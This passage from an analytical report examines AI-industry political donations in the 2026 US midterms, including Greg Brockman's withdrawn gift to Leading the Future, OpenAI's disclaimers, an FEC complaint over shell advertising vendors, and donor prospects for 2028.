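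On 11 June, Brockman told staff on Slack that he felt "terrible" that the group "keeps reflecting on the company", according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (2026), which takes the quotes from the *New York Times*. NDTV Profit attributes his withdrawal to a staff backlash after the Bores race, but he sent the message 12 days before New York voted.

The second gift was already late before the May meeting, so employee pressure cannot explain the whole delay. Brockman may already have been hesitating, or the network may not have needed the money yet. But his message suggests that employee pressure helped turn the delay into a decision. Staff had warned that OpenAI could lose talent to Anthropic, according to Emarat Al Youm's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026), a summary of leaked messages published by the news site Semafor. The threat is serious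 because Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, publicly supports stricter rules and recruits from the same small group of researchers.

In July, some of the company's staff went further and jointly pledged over $200,000 to Guardrails Alliance, according to The Next Web. One observer, Revanur, saw this as a good sign for the company because staff felt able to "criticize and even flatly oppose the actions of their leaders" (press article reproduced by the Center for Political Accountability, 2026).

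The withdrawal cost Leading the Future a quarter of the $100 million it would otherwise have had from the Brockmans, Andreessen Horowitz and the firm's founders. It probably had little effect on advertising in 2026, since the network finished with just over $20 million unspent. The first $25 million continued to draw criticism after Brockman stopped giving. On 21 October, Reuters contrasted his donation with his signature on Trump's voluntary safety accord, in which he agreed to work with independent auditors. Charlie Blaettler of Guardrails Alliance accused industry leaders of paying "lip service to regulation".

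### Conway and Altman

Conway had given $500,000, so his departure cost the network very little money. But he was its only named Democratic funder, according to NDTV Profit, and it needs Democratic votes in the Senate to override state laws. Conway started a separate effort to improve relations between Silicon Valley and the Democrats.

Greg Casar, the Progressive Caucus chair, thought the campaign against AI money was working. After the news about Brockman, he said progressives had tried to make the network "as toxic as AIPAC", according to Common Dreams' *'Stand With the People'* (2026). Conway's decision two weeks later is consistent with Casar's view, because an investor with Democratic friends has more to lose from such a reputation.

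Altman's view of the spending seems to have changed over the summer. On 3 June, after meeting Senator Bernie Sanders in Washington, he said he would make no donations himself but defended those who did. If rivals were using money "to gang up on us, we have to be able to fight back", he said (Birnbaum, 2026, *Sam Altman rules out donations in 2026 US elections, backs funding reform*). He also said he would love to see money out of politics.

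By 5 October OpenAI's chief executive was saying, in Stan's paraphrase, that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Townhall's headline, *OpenAI CEO Admits AI Election Spending Flopped Massively* (2026), was much stronger. The paraphrase could mean that the money was failing to elect allies or that it was making the industry less popular. Either would be awkward for him to say a month before the election, while a group that OpenAI's president had helped to fund was still buying advertisements.

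### What OpenAI says about Leading the Future

In its main statement on the subject, *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026), OpenAI said it had given nothing to super PACs, candidates or campaigns and had no employee-funded political committee. It described the Brockmans' support for Leading the Future as personal and said it did not direct the group or "have visibility into their operations".

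Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, told Transformer in May that four entities funded his project and that "OpenAI is just one of them". He later said the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future's spokesman replied that no part of its network had ever received money from OpenAI, and an OpenAI spokeswoman said that neither the company nor the Brockmans had donated to Build American AI or been involved with it.

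Leamer may have been using the company's name as shorthand for Brockman. Leading the Future's filings support OpenAI's denial, but Build American AI's donors are secret, so outsiders cannot check the denial for that group. The Brockmans supported the non-profit indirectly. They supplied about half of what Leading the Future raised in 2025, and the super PAC gave Build American AI $5 million that year.

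Lehane's role is the weakest part of OpenAI's account. The company acknowledges that he was consulted when the super PAC was being set up, but says he is not currently involved. Transformer reports that people in AI policy believe he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the group's two leaders, and that neither organisation denied it when asked. If he did pick Vlasto, he would have had a lasting influence on the group even without further contact.

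OpenAI also said that groups campaigning on AI should not use "astroturfing", which means disguising a paid campaign as a grassroots one. Days later, Build American AI admitted that an outside vendor was behind a set of anonymous accounts on X.

### The Delaware companies

On 5 May, Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed a complaint with the FEC against Leading the Future's two advertising arms, Think Big and American Mission, over their payments. Think Big had paid 96.8 per cent of its $6.7 million in spending to Lantern Production Consultants, and American Mission had paid 94.4 per cent of its $4.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group.

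Both companies were registered in Delaware on 30 October 2025, about a month before the advertising began. Both listed mail centres in Nevada as their addresses, and the Center found no website for either. Summit Ridge's only other known client was the Florida committee that Leading the Future funds. American Mission reported paying Summit Ridge for television and digital advertising, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. By late October, the two companies had together received about $38.7 million, according to Sledge's figures.

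Federal law requires a political committee to report the name and address of anyone it pays more than $200 in a year, with the date, amount and purpose. A committee that hires an advertising agency normally has to name only the agency, even if the agency then pays a film crew and a television station. The Center argues that this rule covers only a genuine business dealing at arm's length with the committee, and that if the two companies merely pass money on, the committees must name the people who did the work.

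If the filings list only Lantern and Summit Ridge and not the suppliers, outsiders cannot check whether the network shares vendors with a candidate, which makes the coordination rules harder to enforce.

Shanna Ports, a lawyer at the Center, suggested that the suppliers may not want to appear in the filings, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of Sledge's article. Some consultants may fear losing other clients if they are seen working for AI investors. But the companies existed months before the backlash against the Bores campaign, so the motive may be more ordinary, such as hiding the network's strategy from its opponents.

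Leading the Future told Wired that its tactics are legal but did not respond to Sledge's questions. It may have given the FEC a fuller answer, which would stay confidential until the case closes. As of late October, the FEC had no quorum and could not act on the complaint, so nobody had ruled on whether the arrangement broke the law.

An earlier case suggests that a full commission would not have moved quickly either. In July 2020, Campaign Legal Center accused Trump's campaign of hiding hundreds of millions of dollars in payments by routing them through firms that senior campaign officials had created or managed. The Center was still waiting for a decision more than 600 days later, when it sued the FEC, according to its *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2022). At that pace, the complaint about the AI committees would still be undecided at the end of 2027.

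### Pressure on Anthropic and Public First

Anthropic seems to have faced no comparable staff revolt. Many of its employees supported the same side and gave their own money to Bores or Public First. Anthropic gave its second $20 million in July, a month after Bores lost.

The criticism of Anthropic came from outside the company. Bores's opponents attacked him for its support, and Micah Lasher promised after winning to take direction from neither company. Anthropic also had to protect its stock-market debut, which HR NEWS (2026) expected to be the largest in history. It had banned the use of its gifts in elections, which gave it a defense that Brockman lacked. The ban did not cover Dario Amodei's personal $1 million, but that was much smaller than the Brockmans' gift and went to a cause that most of his employees supported.

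Most of Public First's other donors gave anonymously through its non-profit, so colleagues, customers and reporters could not press them to stop. OpenAI's staff could object to Brockman's gift because he had made it openly. Future donors could avoid similar objections by giving anonymously through a non-profit.

### Money left over and plans for 2028

Leading the Future can carry its remaining $20 million into the next election. Neither it nor Public First seems to have announced a budget or a list of targets for 2028. Public First's published goals are about legislation in 2027.

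Tomorrow Together, a smaller Democratic group that wants new limits on AI and data centres, has the clearest plans. It spent $6.5 million on the midterms. In mid-November it announced a research project, with an initial $1.1 million, on how to talk to voters about AI before the next presidential campaign, according to Riccardi's *Democratic political group launches new push to shape AI agenda before 2028*. Its co-founder Rob Flaherty said voters had not known which party to trust on AI at the start of the cycle, and that Democrats now had the lead. If both parties' presidential candidates compete to sound tougher on AI, the industry could have more trouble finding candidates to back in 2028 than it did in 2026. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, a likely Republican candidate, has already distanced himself from Trump's position.

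### Will the donors come back?

The donors who pulled back had something to lose, which is a reason to expect less money. Brockman depends on employees who can leave for a competitor, and Conway wants good relations with Democrats. Other executives in similar positions can now see how a large, public gift might hurt them.

That argument applies less well to Andreessen Horowitz, the network's largest source of money. The venture capital firm has fewer employees than OpenAI and does not sell a product to the public, so it is harder to boycott. The firm has not publicly withdrawn. In October, Reuters counted $50 million from the firm and its founders, the same total as at the end of March, so they appear to have given nothing in between. However, the network still had plenty of money.

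The sums are also tiny compared with the companies' value. Birnbaum reported in June that a share sale could value OpenAI at nearly $1 trillion. The Brockmans' $25 million is about 0.0025 per cent of that, so a law that made the company even slightly more valuable would repay the gift. But a controversy that lowered OpenAI's value by only 0.01 per cent would cost shareholders about $100 million, four times the gift. With so much at stake, the industry has reason to keep seeking influence, but to do so quietly.

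Technology companies already have some less visible routes to political influence. *The Democratic Fundraiser Opening Doors for Big Tech* (Shaw, 2026) describes Helen Milby, who raises money for the New Democrats, a group of centrist members of Congress. She also runs a non-profit that connects technology executives with Congress and advises Chamber of Progress, an industry-backed group trying to shape the party's AI agenda. Meta committed $65 million to two state-level committees, according to the Los Angeles Times, and state races get much less national attention than congressional ones. AI executives who met Trump in late September had given more than $220 million to his super PAC and other projects linked to him, according to a Public Citizen analysis cited by Common Dreams.

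Overall corporate election spending also rose, to about $737 million by late October, which HR NEWS reports was 60 per cent more than in 2024. The crypto industry's Fairshake spent about $130 million in 2024 and $166 million in 2026. Fairshake's donors gave again after an election they considered a success, but AI donors have much less reason to consider 2026 a success.

Investors will most likely keep funding campaigns openly, while executives who worry about employees and customers give less or give where their names will not appear. Build American AI's tax return for 2026, due in 2027, will show its total income but not its donors. If the non-profit's income keeps rising while gifts to Leading the Future fall, that would suggest donors have shifted to giving anonymously.
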